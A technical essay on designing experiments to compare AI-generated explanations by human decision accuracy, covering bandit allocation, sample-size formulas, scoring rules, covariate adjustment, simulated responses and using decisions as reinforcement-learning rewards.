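A small example with eight explanations and 800 decisions shows the gain. One explanation has a true accuracy of 70%, another has 65%, and the other six have 50%. The probabilities in the table are normal approximations that use each explanation's decisions from all rounds.

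| Method | Decisions for each of the last two | Decisions for the first to drop out | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 100 | none drop out | 77% |
| Successive Rejects | 179 | 45 | 84% |
| Successive halving | 232 | 33 | 86% |

Equal allocation would need about 200 decisions per explanation, or 1,600 in total, to match successive halving. Nearly all the difficulty is in separating 70% from 65%, and equal allocation uses three quarters of its decisions on explanations that are clearly worse.

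### Why the gaps determine the budget

To find the best of many explanations, we have to rule out each of the others, and the cost of each comparison again grows with one over the squared gap, so the costs add up. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, measure the difficulty of the problem by

H = Σ 1 / (p* − pᵢ)²,

where p* is the accuracy of the best candidate and the sum runs over all the others. In the example of eight, the close rival contributes 1/0.05² = 400 and the six poor explanations contribute 1/0.2² = 25 each, so H is 550.

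If the experimenter can continue until they are sure enough, the number of decisions needed to find the best candidate with error probability δ grows as H × log(1/δ). Carpentier and Locatelli proved that this rate doesn't carry over to a budget fixed in advance, as researchers had generally expected it to. If H isn't known beforehand, every method needs on the order of H × log(K) × log(1/δ) decisions on some problems. The extra log(K) factor arises because the experimenter must plan how fast to eliminate candidates without knowing how hard the problem is. Successive Rejects achieves this rate, so no other method can beat it by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems.

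H shows how the budget has to grow when gaps shrink or candidates are added. Choosing the budget itself still takes a simulation, because the constants in the proofs are as large as 400.

For 20 explanations whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, H is typically about 7,700. The runner-up, usually about 1.8 points behind the best, accounts for almost 3,000 of that. So 1,000 decisions are far too few to identify the best explanation reliably, even with a good algorithm.

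### A tournament to find persuasive people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used elimination to find the most persuasive members of the public to compare with AI systems. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with someone trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The outcome was a change of opinion instead of a right or wrong decision, but it has the same kind of noise, because people's answers move for many reasons other than the persuader's skill.

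The tournament ran for four rounds over three weeks, and the persuaders with the highest estimated ability advanced to each new round. The 1,154 persuaders held 9,475 conversations with 2,634 people, or about eight conversations per persuader. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and the 87 who took part had held 13 conversations on average. The tournament therefore gave stronger candidates more conversations each, as successive halving does.

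Hackenburg and colleagues then measured the 87 selected persuaders again in 993 new conversations. They shifted opinions by 7.2 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic (95% interval 5.8 to 8.7). A separate group of 132 randomly recruited persuaders shifted them by 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1). Luck in the tournament cannot explain the 2.5-point gap, because the conversations were new. Some of the gap may still be due to factors other than selection, since the selected group had had more practice, earned twice the hourly rate, got four days' notice, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

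The small spread in ability between persuaders also suggests that selection could not have helped much. Hackenburg and colleagues' pooled estimate of the standard deviation of true ability within a group of persuaders is only 0.7 points. If the entrants varied that little, picking the best tenth without error would have gained about 1.2 points. For the elite debaters in the same study, the model estimated a spread of zero, so all the differences between them looked like chance.

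The same paper estimates an effect for each human persuader in its first two studies, 318 estimates in all, to see whether anyone matched the AI systems' average of 13.9 points. After shrinkage, the best individual estimate was 9.9 points. Without shrinkage, three of the 318 were significantly higher than the AI average at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would be expected to do so by luck, so the three are no evidence that anyone was better.

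### Adaptive allocation with learners

In the tournament, the researchers wanted to find good persuaders, however many conversations went to poor ones. A teacher choosing between explanations might also want to limit how often poor ones are shown, because each one goes to a real student. Thompson sampling is a bandit algorithm designed for this situation. For right-or-wrong outcomes, it counts each explanation's successes and failures, starting with a few imaginary ones. For each new learner, it draws a random accuracy for every explanation from the range its counts make plausible (a Beta distribution) and shows the explanation with the highest draw. It shows explanations with good records more and more often, but still occasionally tries uncertain ones.

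*AXIS* (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2016) used it to choose among learners' own explanations of maths problems. The study recruited 150 people online to work through four problems. They wrote 60 to 72 explanations per problem, and an automatic filter kept 9 to 12 of these, based on their length and on how the writers rated their own knowledge and the explanation. Learners then rated the explanations they saw from 1 to 10.

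Those ratings served as the reward. Williams and colleagues considered rewarding explanations by whether the learner got the next problem right, but judged this too noisy and too dependent on things outside the system's control. With around ten explanations per problem and 150 learners, each explanation could have had only about 15 readers on average, so its estimated success rate would have had a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The algorithm counted a rating of 7 as seven successes and three failures, which treats one learner's opinion as ten independent observations. If learners' ratings of the same explanation vary by more than about 1.5 points, the algorithm's uncertainty shrinks too quickly.

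They then tested the explanations on 524 new people. People who saw the explanations the system favoured improved by 12 percentage points from the practice problems to the test, while those who saw only the answers improved by 2.7. Explanations that the filter had rejected produced a gain of 2 points. The favoured explanations did not differ significantly from ones written by an experienced instructional designer. So a system that chose by ratings found explanations that helped people solve problems. But the experiment doesn't show how much the bandit contributed, since the comparison with the rejected explanations mainly tests the filter.

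*Using Adaptive Experiments to Rapidly Help Students* (2022) describes a later classroom deployment of Thompson sampling whose results suggested no difference between the conditions. When the conditions do not differ, adaptive allocation cannot help anyone, but it can still distort the statistics.

### What adaptive allocation costs

In *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019) measured the distortion by comparing Thompson sampling with random assignment in simulations of two teaching conditions. They used sample sizes that give 80% power when the groups are equal in size.

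With right-or-wrong outcomes, Thompson sampling reduced the power to 57%, and doubling the number of students brought it back to 79%. Power falls because the algorithm sends most students to the condition that looks better, so the other condition has too few to measure. When the two conditions were equally good, a standard test found a difference 9.4% of the time instead of 5.0%, averaged over all the simulated outcome types.

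Thompson sampling also biases the estimates. In one simulation, the worse condition's true success rate was 35%, but its average estimate was 28%, even with 11 times the usual number of students. A condition that starts with bad luck gets few further students, so its estimate stays too low, while one that starts with good luck gets many more, so its estimate soon falls back to the true rate.

Students did benefit from Thompson sampling. At twice the usual sample size, it assigned 8.4% of them to the worse condition, compared with 25% for running an ordinary experiment first and then switching everyone to the apparent winner.

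Changes in scores over time cause the most serious errors. Rafferty and colleagues simulated experiments in which later students scored better for reasons unrelated to the teaching. If one of two equally effective conditions happened to do well early on, the algorithm assigned it more of the later students, which raised its average and led the algorithm to assign it still more. In the most extreme version, the test falsely found a difference 95% of the time. Such drift is plausible in decision experiments, since Shu and colleagues found that participants became slightly more accurate with practice.

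Successive halving avoids most of this problem when choosing a winner, because it splits each round equally, so all the remaining candidates have faced the same mix of early and late participants. Comparisons between a finalist and an explanation that dropped out early are less reliable. In the example with eight explanations, such a comparison would set 232 decisions against 33, and the standard error of the gap would be about 9 points, compared with 7 under equal allocation. The method also leaves very little data for learning later why some explanations failed.

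Collecting preferences instead of outcomes doesn't remove these problems. *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) found that a bandit algorithm based on students' preferences between two alternatives also inflates the false-positive rate. A common compromise is to assign some people at random throughout and let the algorithm assign the rest. *Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (2021) proposes methods of this kind. For a decision-based reward, the cheapest protection is probably to give the current explanation a fixed share of every round as a comparison, and to measure the final winner on new decisions.

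### The best, the full order, or one that is good enough

The number of decisions needed to rank explanations depends heavily on the ranking's purpose. Finding the single best explanation takes many decisions because it has to be distinguished from the runner-up. Putting all the explanations in order takes even more, since every pair of neighbours in the ranking has to be distinguished.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages, using more than 120,000 side-by-side comparisons by over 1,900 listeners. It fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often listeners will prefer one system to the other. Even with this much data, the systems in second and third place were statistically tied. A sample of about 100 listeners gave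 a ranking close to the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.95, though that still allows one neighbouring pair to be in the wrong order. The systems' win rates ranged from 19% to 70%, and successive versions of one explanation system would be much closer together.

Accepting any candidate within some distance ε of the best is much cheaper. Zhao and colleagues show that successive halving does this without being told ε, and that the difficulty then depends on

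H₂(ε) = [1 / g(ε/2)] × max (i / Δᵢ²).

Δᵢ is the gap between the best candidate and the one ranked i-th. The maximum runs over the candidates more than ε below the best, and g(ε/2) is the number of candidates within ε/2 of the best. The budget needed is smaller when there are more good candidates, because any of them is acceptable. For the 20 explanations with a spread of 4 points, H₂ is typically about 5,900 if only the best is acceptable and about 1,200 if anything within 4 points of it is.

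When there are more candidates than the budget can test, ignoring some of them can lead to a better choice. Zhao and colleagues propose a version of successive halving that runs on random subsets of increasing size, for budgets too small to try every candidate even once. Ignoring some candidates can also help when the budget is split equally among the rest. If we drop ten of the 20 explanations before anyone reads them and give the other ten 100 decisions each, the winner's true accuracy averages 63.9%, compared with 63.7% when we test all 20.

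Training mostly needs explanations that are good enough, because the goal is high average accuracy across the explanations the model learns to write. Choosing the second-best of 20 lowers accuracy by a point or two, and the exact order of the 20 doesn't matter. Bandit researchers call the chosen candidate's average shortfall from the best one simple regret. In the example with 1,000 decisions, it is just under 4 points, although the chosen explanation usually isn't the best one.

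This also changes how a developer should spread decisions over cases. Using all 1,000 decisions on the Neptune claim improves one explanation by 3.7 points over a random choice. Using 100 on each of ten claims, with five candidates per claim, improves each explanation by only about 1.6 points, but the total gain is about 16 points. With 100 claims, two candidates each and five readers per candidate, the gain is about 0.4 points per claim, but the total is more than ten times the gain from the Neptune claim alone. No individual choice among those 100 is trustworthy, and nobody could tell which of the chosen explanations were the better ones. That is acceptable for training as long as the model can learn from what the many slightly better choices have in common.

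## Getting more information from each decision

The sample sizes so far are based on scoring each decision only as right or wrong, with the researcher knowing nothing else about the person who made it. A study designer can change what people report, which cases they judge, who sees which explanation, and how the analysis uses data from before the study. Each of these changes can reduce the number of decisions needed, but some can also make matters worse.

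### A probability instead of a verdict

Recording only "right" or "wrong" loses information. Suppose a measure follows a normal distribution and a researcher replaces each value with "above the median" or "below the median". If the average then rises by a small fraction d of the standard deviation, the share of values above the old median rises by 0.40d, because 0.40 is the height of the normal curve at its centre. Each above-or-below value has a variance of 0.25, so the split data have 0.40²/0.25 = 64% of the original precision. The researcher therefore needs 100 split values to match the precision of 64 unsplit ones.

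A decision is a similar split if people weigh the evidence and answer "true" once it passes some threshold. On that model, recording only the answer keeps about 62% of the information when 60% of people are right, but about 34% when 90% are right, because nearly everyone is then on the same side of the threshold.

To get some of it back, the researcher can ask recipients how likely they think the claim is to be true and score the answer with a scoring rule, which turns a reported probability and the actual outcome into a number. Band and colleagues give the standard definitions. A rule is proper if people get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. In the version where higher is better, it is

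1 − (y − s)²,

where s is the reported probability that the claim is true, and y is 1 if it is true and 0 if not.

The Neptune claim is true, so y = 1. A recipient who reports 80% scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, one who reports 50% scores 0.75, and one who reports 30% scores 0.51. A right-or-wrong reward would give the first 1 and the last 0. Recipients get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If they believe the probability is q and report s, their expected loss is q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (s − q)². Only the second part depends on the report, and it is smallest when s = q. Under a simpler score such as 1 − |y − s|, someone who is 70% sure would maximise their expected score by claiming to be certain.

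If two groups of ideal readers would decide correctly 60% and 65% of the time, and they reported exactly the probabilities their evidence supports, their average Brier scores would be 0.765 and 0.783, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.16. The gap is only 1.75 points, but the scores vary so much less than right-or-wrong answers that the sample-size formula gives about 960 reports per explanation instead of 1,470.

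Real people report less well than this. If everyone always answers 0% or 100%, the Brier score is the same as the right-or-wrong reward. If everyone always claims to be 90% sure of their answer, the score is just that reward rescaled, so the saving is zero in both cases. Reports help only to the extent that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

The evidence that people's confidence is accurate is mixed. In Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, people judged the AI's answer far more accurately on problems they thought they could solve. A study by He and colleagues found that people systematically misjudged their overall performance on logic questions, and those who overestimated themselves relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed people the correct answers, and why their own were wrong, made their self-assessments more accurate. That study measured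 self-assessment over the whole task, and people's confidence in single answers may be more or less accurate. The incentive to report confidence carefully is also weak. By the formula above, a report that is 10 percentage points off lowers the score by 0.01 on average, which would be one cent if a perfect score earned a one-dollar bonus.

The logarithmic score that Band and colleagues train with is also strictly proper, but it is risky with human reports. A person who puts 0% on the right answer scores minus infinity, so one careless click can ruin an average. The Brier score avoids this because it can't fall below 0.

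Scoring probabilities also rewards explanations that move people from 70% to 90% confidence in a correct answer, even if nobody's decision changes. That may be desirable if, for example, a doctor would act differently at 90%. If only the final choice matters, a developer should still record it and check that it improves.

### Starting from a first answer

A researcher can also ask people to decide both before and after they see the explanation. Persuasion researchers do this routinely, as in the tournament for persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected the same 0-to-100 ratings from 76,977 people in the UK before and after a conversation with a language model.

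Hackenburg and colleagues used the first answer as a covariate in a regression. If the first and second answers both have variance σ² and their correlation is r, this leaves a variance of σ²(1 − r²), which is never larger than σ². Subtracting the first answer from the second instead gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), which is smaller than σ² only if r is above 0.5.

With right-or-wrong decisions, the correlation between the first and final decisions is often too low for subtracting the first to help. Suppose 60% of people are right at first, 15% switch from wrong to right after reading the explanation, and 10% switch from right to wrong. Then 65% are right at the end, and the correlation is 0.47. The variance is 0.23 for the final decision, 0.25 for the change, and 0.18 for the final decision after regression adjustment. Subtracting therefore makes the data slightly noisier, while regression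 gives the same precision with 22% fewer decisions.

People may also respond differently to an explanation once they have committed to an answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found across six survey experiments that measuring people repeatedly tended to give the same results as measuring them once, with much better precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test with 13,163 people, six experiments and three samples. The effect was smaller when people answered twice in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although most of these differences were not individually significant. They still recommend the design for most purposes because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. They estimate that an experiment that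 needs about 1,000 people with one measurement needs only 200 to 600 with two, depending on how strongly the two answers correlate.

That recommendation may not carry over to right-or-wrong decisions. If answering twice shrinks the gap between two explanations by 20%, roughly the average in their data, detecting the smaller gap takes 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many decisions. A 22% saving doesn't make up for that. The correlation would have to be above 0.6 for answering twice to reduce the number of decisions needed. These experiments were about political attitudes, and nobody knows whether a first guess about a factual claim has the same effect, so a designer should pilot asking for one before relying on it.

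Whichever design they choose, researchers should calculate changes from the recorded answers rather than ask people whether their opinions changed. Jordan and colleagues report that many students in one of the 2021 experiments said their opinions had not changed when their answers had.

### Cases that people sometimes get wrong

If nearly everyone already decides a case correctly, an explanation has little room to help. Suppose that one explanation raises the log-odds of a correct decision by Δ compared with another, on easy and hard cases alike. Near an accuracy of p, that moves accuracy by about Δ × p(1 − p). The variance of each decision is also p(1 − p), so the formula for the number of decisions becomes

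n ≈ 7.85 × 2 / [Δ² × p(1 − p)].

The information from each decision is therefore proportional to p(1 − p). The table uses Δ = 0.21, the value that separates 60% from 65% accuracy, and takes p as the midpoint between the two explanations' accuracies.

| Accuracy on the cases | Gap between explanations | Decisions per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 points | 1,380 |
| 60% | 5.1 points | 1,430 |
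| 70% | 4.5 points | 1,640 |
| 80% | 3.4 points | 2,150 |
| 90% | 1.9 points | 3,820 |

Cases that 90% of people get right need about 2.8 times as many decisions as cases that 50% get right. Choosing more carefully between 40% and 60% gains almost nothing, so the practical advice is to leave out the cases that almost everyone gets right or wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise picked ten political issues with moderate initial support for the first stage of their study, because someone who already rates a policy at 95 can't move up much.

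The formula assumes that the explanation shifts the log-odds equally in every case, which is often false. An accuracy of 50% on a true-or-false question can mean that half the readers know the answer, or that everyone is guessing about something no explanation could clarify. Cases where everyone is guessing look ideal in the table but yield no information about the explanations. A pilot with two or three different explanations can show in which cases they affect readers' answers.

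The pilot data are noisy too. If ten people judge each case, the measured accuracy on a case that people get right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 15 points, so many of the cases that look closest to 50% do so by chance. The designer should therefore select cases using pilot decisions made with no explanation or with an old system's explanations, so that chance results for the new system in the pilot can't bias the comparison.

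Selecting cases also changes what is measured, because a system that is 5 points better on borderline claims may be no better, or worse, on the ordinary mix that users bring to it. One remedy is to over-represent borderline cases and then weight each decision by how common its kind of case is in real use, though the weighting cancels some of the reduction in the number of decisions needed. Selecting so strictly that few cases remain is also unwise, since collecting more decisions on the same cases cannot make up for having too few of them.

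### Giving each person both systems

Differences in skill between people cancel out if everyone judges some cases with system A's explanations and some with system B's. Let m be the number of decisions each person makes with each system and r the correlation between two decisions by the same person. The gap between a person's two accuracies then has variance

2σ²(1 − r) / m.

When separate groups see the two systems, the corresponding variance for one person from each group is 2σ²[1 + (m − 1)r] / m, where 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect. With r = 0.1, comparing 60% with 65% takes about 430 people in total if each person makes 20 decisions with one system, and about 130 if each person makes ten decisions with each system.

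This assumes that everyone benefits equally from the better explanations. If the benefit varied between people by about 11 points, as it did in Guo and colleagues' trial, the study would need about 170 people. The difference between two decent systems probably varies less from person to person than the difference between a hint and no hint, so the number needed is likely to be between the two figures.

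No one can judge the same case twice, so the designer splits the cases into two sets and uses four groups of people. Two groups judge set 1 with system A and set 2 with system B, one group starting with set 1 and the other with set 2. The other two groups judge set 1 with system B and set 2 with system A, again in both orders. With this design, called counterbalancing, every case appears under both systems, so a hard case can't count against only one of them, and any general improvement with practice affects both equally.

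Counterbalancing doesn't remove every effect of order. Suppose system A's explanations teach people to check dates, and they keep doing so when they move on to system B. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out the consequence for a design with two periods. Someone's second answer contains a carry-over effect from whatever they saw first. Call δ the average carry-over among people who saw B first minus the average among people who saw A first. The gap in the first period is τ, the true advantage of A. The gap in the second period is τ + δ, so pooling the two gives

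τ + δ/2.

If seeing A first adds 4 points to people's later accuracy and seeing B first adds nothing, δ is −4 points, and a true advantage of 5 points for A looks like 3. Detecting a 3-point advantage takes 2.8 times as many decisions as detecting a 5-point one. Carry-over that is the same in both orders does not bias the estimate.

The gain in precision can justify this risk. Liu and Zhang reanalyse an experiment that asked 453 people about government spending both on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The standard error was 0.033 on a three-point scale using both answers from each person, and 0.070 using only the first. Reaching 0.033 with one answer per person would have taken about 4.5 times as many people.

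Many researchers pool the data if a test detects no carry-over, but Liu and Zhang show why this fails. In the same experiment, the smallest treatment effect detectable with 80% power from the first answers was 0.20 scale points, but the smallest detectable carry-over gap was 0.34. A study large enough to rule out a harmful carry-over gap is therefore large enough to do without pooling. The intervals researchers report after such a test are also too narrow. In a calculation based on this experiment, the nominal 95% interval contained the true effect only 43% of the time when the carry-over gap was 0.19 points.

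They recommend deciding on pooling in advance, arguing from the subject matter that the carry-over gap should be small, and reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the result. If the pooled estimate is t standard errors from zero, it stays significant until a carry-over gap that inflates it reaches 2(1 − 1.96/t) times the estimate. For a study with 80% power and a result of the expected size, t is 2.8 and the limit is 0.6 times the estimate. An estimate of 5 points would then stay significant with a carry-over gap of up to 3 points. In the eight published papers that Liu and Zhang could check, the estimated carry-over gap averaged 0.35 times the effect.

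People who catch one system in a glaring mistake may carry their distrust over to the next one. Feedback also has lasting effects, which differ between people. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately after the tutorial corrected them. So it is safer to withhold the correct answers until a participant has finished with both systems.

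Longer and more repetitive studies may also lose participants. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* explains that the expected gain in precision assumes the design doesn't reduce the sample. A design that cuts the variance by 15% but leads 15% of participants to quit gains no precision, and if more people quit under one system than the other, the comparison is biased.

### Adjusting for what the researcher already knows

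Online companies face a similar problem, with noisy users and small effects, and they commonly solve it with data from before the experiment. The best-known method is CUPED, short for "controlled experiments using pre-experiment data", which Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023), in *From Augmentation to Decomposition*, trace to a 2013 paper. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) gives a compact derivation. Let Ȳ be the average outcome in one group, X̄ the group's average on some earlier measure, and X̄ₐ the average of that measure over everyone in the study. The adjusted average is

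Ȳ − θ(X̄ − X̄ₐ).

If one group has, by chance, better readers, X̄ is above X̄ₐ and the adjustment lowers that group's result. Random assignment makes the term in brackets zero on average, so the adjustment introduces no bias. The θ that gives the lowest variance is the covariance of Y and X divided by the variance of X. With this θ, the variance of the group's result is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between X and Y.

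Adjusting for a variable that has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome saves only 9% of the decisions, while a correlation of 0.7 saves 49%. Web search is a favourable case because people's search habits are stable. *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) cites a saving of more than 45% when measuring queries per user, achieved by adjusting for the same person's queries in the week before. A single right-or-wrong decision is much harder to predict.

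The natural earlier measure in a decision study is the person's unaided accuracy. If each person first makes ten decisions without explanations and then ten with one system, the two averages have a correlation of 0.53 when r between single decisions is 0.1. Adjusting for unaided accuracy then reduces the variance by 28%, but it requires ten extra decisions per person. If people made all 20 decisions with the explanations instead, the study would need about 430 people, compared with 400 with the adjustment. An unaided test is therefore hardly worth running just for the adjustment. The adjustment makes more sense when records of unaided accuracy already exist, for example because a platform has tested its annotators before.

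Case difficulty is easier to adjust for, since one pilot can supply an estimate for every later study. Guo and colleagues' estimate of the spread in difficulty corresponds to about 12 points of accuracy, or around 5% of the variance of a decision. A spread of 20 points would account for 17%. If every case appears equally often under both systems, this counterbalancing already removes the variance, and the regression only needs a term for the case to reflect this.

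All the covariates must predate the explanation. Reading time correlates with accuracy, but the explanation affects reading time, so adjusting for it could remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

### Simulated decisions

A language model can also predict how a person will decide, and researchers can run it on every case and every explanation for little money, but using the predictions in place of people is unsafe. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, analysed two experiments with 600 people each on whether a default option changes people's choices. In the organ donation experiment, the real effect was 4 points, but an estimate that filled in each person's missing response with a model's prediction gave −28 points. In the green energy experiment, the real effect was 25 points and the filled-in estimate was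 −20.

Prediction-powered inference keeps the human decisions and uses the simulated ones only as a correction. Suppose people judge 500 cases with a system's explanations and are right 62% of the time. A model predicts 70% for the same 500 cases and 72% for all 5,000 cases the researcher has. The estimate is then

62% + (72% − 70%) = 64%.

The model is 8 points too optimistic, but the error appears in both predictions and cancels. The remaining difference shows that the 500 cases were slightly harder than the rest. The method stays unbiased even if the simulation is poor, as long as the researcher picks the 500 cases at random. Because the model can judge cases that no person has seen, the correction can also reduce the error from having too few cases.

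A poor simulation can still add noise. Arbour and colleagues show that, when the predictions vary as much as the outcomes, the plain correction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real outcomes. The correction therefore helps only if ρ is above 0.5, the same threshold as for subtracting a first answer. At ρ = 0.3, it raises the variance by 40%. Using the predictions as a covariate in an ordinary regression multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², which lowers it by 9% at the same ρ. If the predictions are useless, the regression gives them a weight near zero. In the organ donation experiment, the plain correction raised the variance by 36%, and the regression lowered it by 2%.

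Arbour and colleagues' savings from regression are small in most of their experiments, and ordinary data often did as well or better.

| Experiment | Saving from simulated responses | Saving from ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation defaults, 600 people | 2% | 4%, from survey answers |
| Green energy defaults, 600 people | 14% | 14%, from survey answers |
| Marketing emails, 42,613 customers | 1% | 3%, from purchase history |
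| Search ranking, 5,000 users | 1% | 16%, from earlier purchases or bookings |

In a review of 50 medical trials, adjusting for covariates cut the variance by a median of 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no ones. The reduction for yes-or-no outcomes is small partly because even a perfect simulator can predict only the probability that someone will be right, not whether they will be right on a given decision. If that probability varies between people and cases with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around a mean of 60%, the simulator can explain at most 0.04/0.24, or 17%, of the variance in whether a decision is right.

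Predicted probabilities work better than predicted yes-or-no answers, which lose information just as real yes-or-no answers do. The model also must not have been given the outcomes it predicts. A language model given none of the experiment's data meets this requirement. A model fitted to the experiment has to predict each person's outcome using a version trained only on the other participants.

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to simulations whose errors are not simple over- or underestimates. It also proposes using a simulation to guess the direction of an effect, so that the test can put most of its 5% error rate on that side. If the researcher puts 4.5% on the predicted side and 0.5% on the other, the sample needed for 80% power falls by about 18% if the guess is right and rises by about 49% if it is wrong.

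In all these methods, the final estimate still depends on human decisions. A developer who rewards a model using only predicted decisions, as Shu and colleagues did in training, doesn't have that protection.

### People who aren't paying attention

Some participants guess at random. If they make up a share c of the sample, a gap of 5 points shrinks to 5(1 − c), and the study needs about 1/(1 − c)² times as many decisions. That is 11% more decisions if 5% of participants guess, and 56% more if 20% do.

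The share of inattentive participants depends heavily on where they come from. Jordan and colleagues put six quality checks into surveys on Prolific and Lucid, two online suppliers of paid participants, and excluded anyone who failed at least two. They removed 38 people (0.9%) on Prolific and 681 (12.3%) on Lucid. After these exclusions, the average effect across their six experiments, for people who answered only once, was still smaller on Lucid (10.5 points) than on Prolific (12.0), calculated from their published estimates. It was 13.1 in a third sample, which a research organisation recruited at random from the US population. The three groups differ in other ways too, but if inattention explains the difference between the two online panels, the same study needs about 30% more people on Lucid than on Prolific.

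Excluding guessers recovers only part of the loss they cause, because the researcher still has to recruit them. If 12% guess and the checks catch all of them, the study needs 14% more recruits than with perfect participants, compared with 29% more if the guessers stay in. The checks should come before the explanation. Otherwise a confusing explanation could cause people to fail, and excluding them would remove that explanation's worst results. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore put a short writing test at the start. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants still dropped out after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The researchers repeated the analysis with each missing answer set to the person's initial opinion, and their conclusions held.

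A bonus for each correct decision can instead reduce guessing itself. If it cuts the share of guessers from 10% to 5%, the study needs about 10% fewer decisions, so the bonus pays for itself as long as it adds less than 11% to the cost of each decision. A pilot can test this, since the effect depends on how many people guess without a bonus. A bonus also gives people a reason to look up the answer. Someone who pastes the claim into a chatbot can pass every attention check and answer correctly without using the explanation. Looking up answers shrinks the gap between good and bad explanations as much as guessing does, but unlike guessing, it can also make a useless explanation look excellent.

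### What remains of the 1,470 decisions

Most of these methods can't be used to compare two explanations of the same claim. The researcher can't choose the case, and can't show anyone both explanations because each person can judge the case only once. If people report probabilities, and this saves half as much as it would with ideal readers, the requirement falls from 1,470 to about 1,210 decisions per explanation. If the platform already has each person's results on ten earlier questions, adjusting for them saves 5%, and simulated decisions might save another 2%, which leaves about 1,130. If 5% of people guess, the number rises to about 1,250.

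When a study compares two explanation systems, each person makes many decisions, so there is more information to lose through a poor design and more to gain through a better one. The table starts with people who each make 20 decisions using only one of the systems. Each later row adds one assumption to those before it, and the savings are rough guesses based on the evidence above.

| Design | Decisions per system | People in total |
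|---|---|---|
| 20 decisions per person, one system each | 4,260 | 430 |
| Ten decisions with each system, benefits varying by 11 points between people | 1,700 | 170 |
| Probability reports, at half the ideal saving | 1,470 | 150 |
| The same cases under both systems, saving 10% of the chance variation | 1,360 | 140 |
| Simulated decisions as a covariate, saving 2% | 1,340 | 130 |
| 5% of participants guess | 1,490 | 150 |
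| 500 cases, with the gap varying by 20 points between cases | 1,980 | 200 |

Without the improvements, but with the same guessing and the same 500 cases, the study would need about 6,300 decisions per system from 630 people. The improvements together cut this by about two thirds, almost entirely by showing each person both systems.

Carry-over can also spoil that step. If a carry-over gap of 2 points makes a true advantage of 5 points look like 4, the last design needs about 380 people instead of 200. Liu and Zhang point out that the first half of each person's decisions is free of carry-over, so it is still a valid experiment. With 200 people, though, the advantage estimated from those decisions would have a standard error of about 3 points, too large to confirm a 5-point advantage.

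## Using raw decisions as the reward in reinforcement learning

A developer could show people every explanation the model writes and use their decisions as the reward, without a second model to predict those decisions. Each reward would be as noisy as the decisions in the earlier comparisons. This noise is less of a problem for training than for ranking, but several common training steps turn otherwise harmless noise into bias.

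### How a reward changes the model

Let π(e | x) be the probability that the model writes explanation e for case x. A policy gradient method samples explanations, collects their rewards, and moves the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) a small step in the direction

(r − b) × ∇ log π(e | x).

The second factor is the direction that makes e more likely, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Explanations become more likely when they earn more than the baseline and less likely when they earn less. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) explains that the average of these steps is an unbiased estimate of the direction that raises the expected reward. The baseline doesn't change that average as long as it doesn't depend on the explanation, but it reduces the noise, since without it every explanation of an easy claim would look good.

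Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method Shu and colleagues used, gets its baseline from other explanations of the same case:

1. The model writes a group of G explanations of one case.
2. Each explanation gets a reward.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the explanation's advantage.
4. The model takes a step that makes each explanation more or less likely in proportion to its advantage.

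GRPO usually also limits how much an explanation's probability can change in one update (clipping) and penalizes drift from the original model.

Suppose the model writes eight explanations of the Neptune claim, one person reads each, and five of the eight decide correctly. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The five explanations whose readers decided correctly get an advantage of +0.77, and the other three get −1.29. If each explanation would lead 60% of readers to the right answer, the model learns to favor those five only because of luck. If all eight readers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. That happens in about 2% of groups when accuracy is 60%, but in 43% when it is 90%.

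### How much of the reward is signal

For an average over K decisions, the reward reliability (the factor B in the shrinkage formula) is

τ² / [τ² + p(1 − p)/K],

where τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies of the explanations the model writes for one case. If τ is 5 points and the average accuracy is 60%, τ² is 0.0025 and the variance of one decision is 0.24, so one decision is about 1% signal. Half of the variance is signal when 0.24/K equals 0.0025, which takes 96 decisions per explanation.

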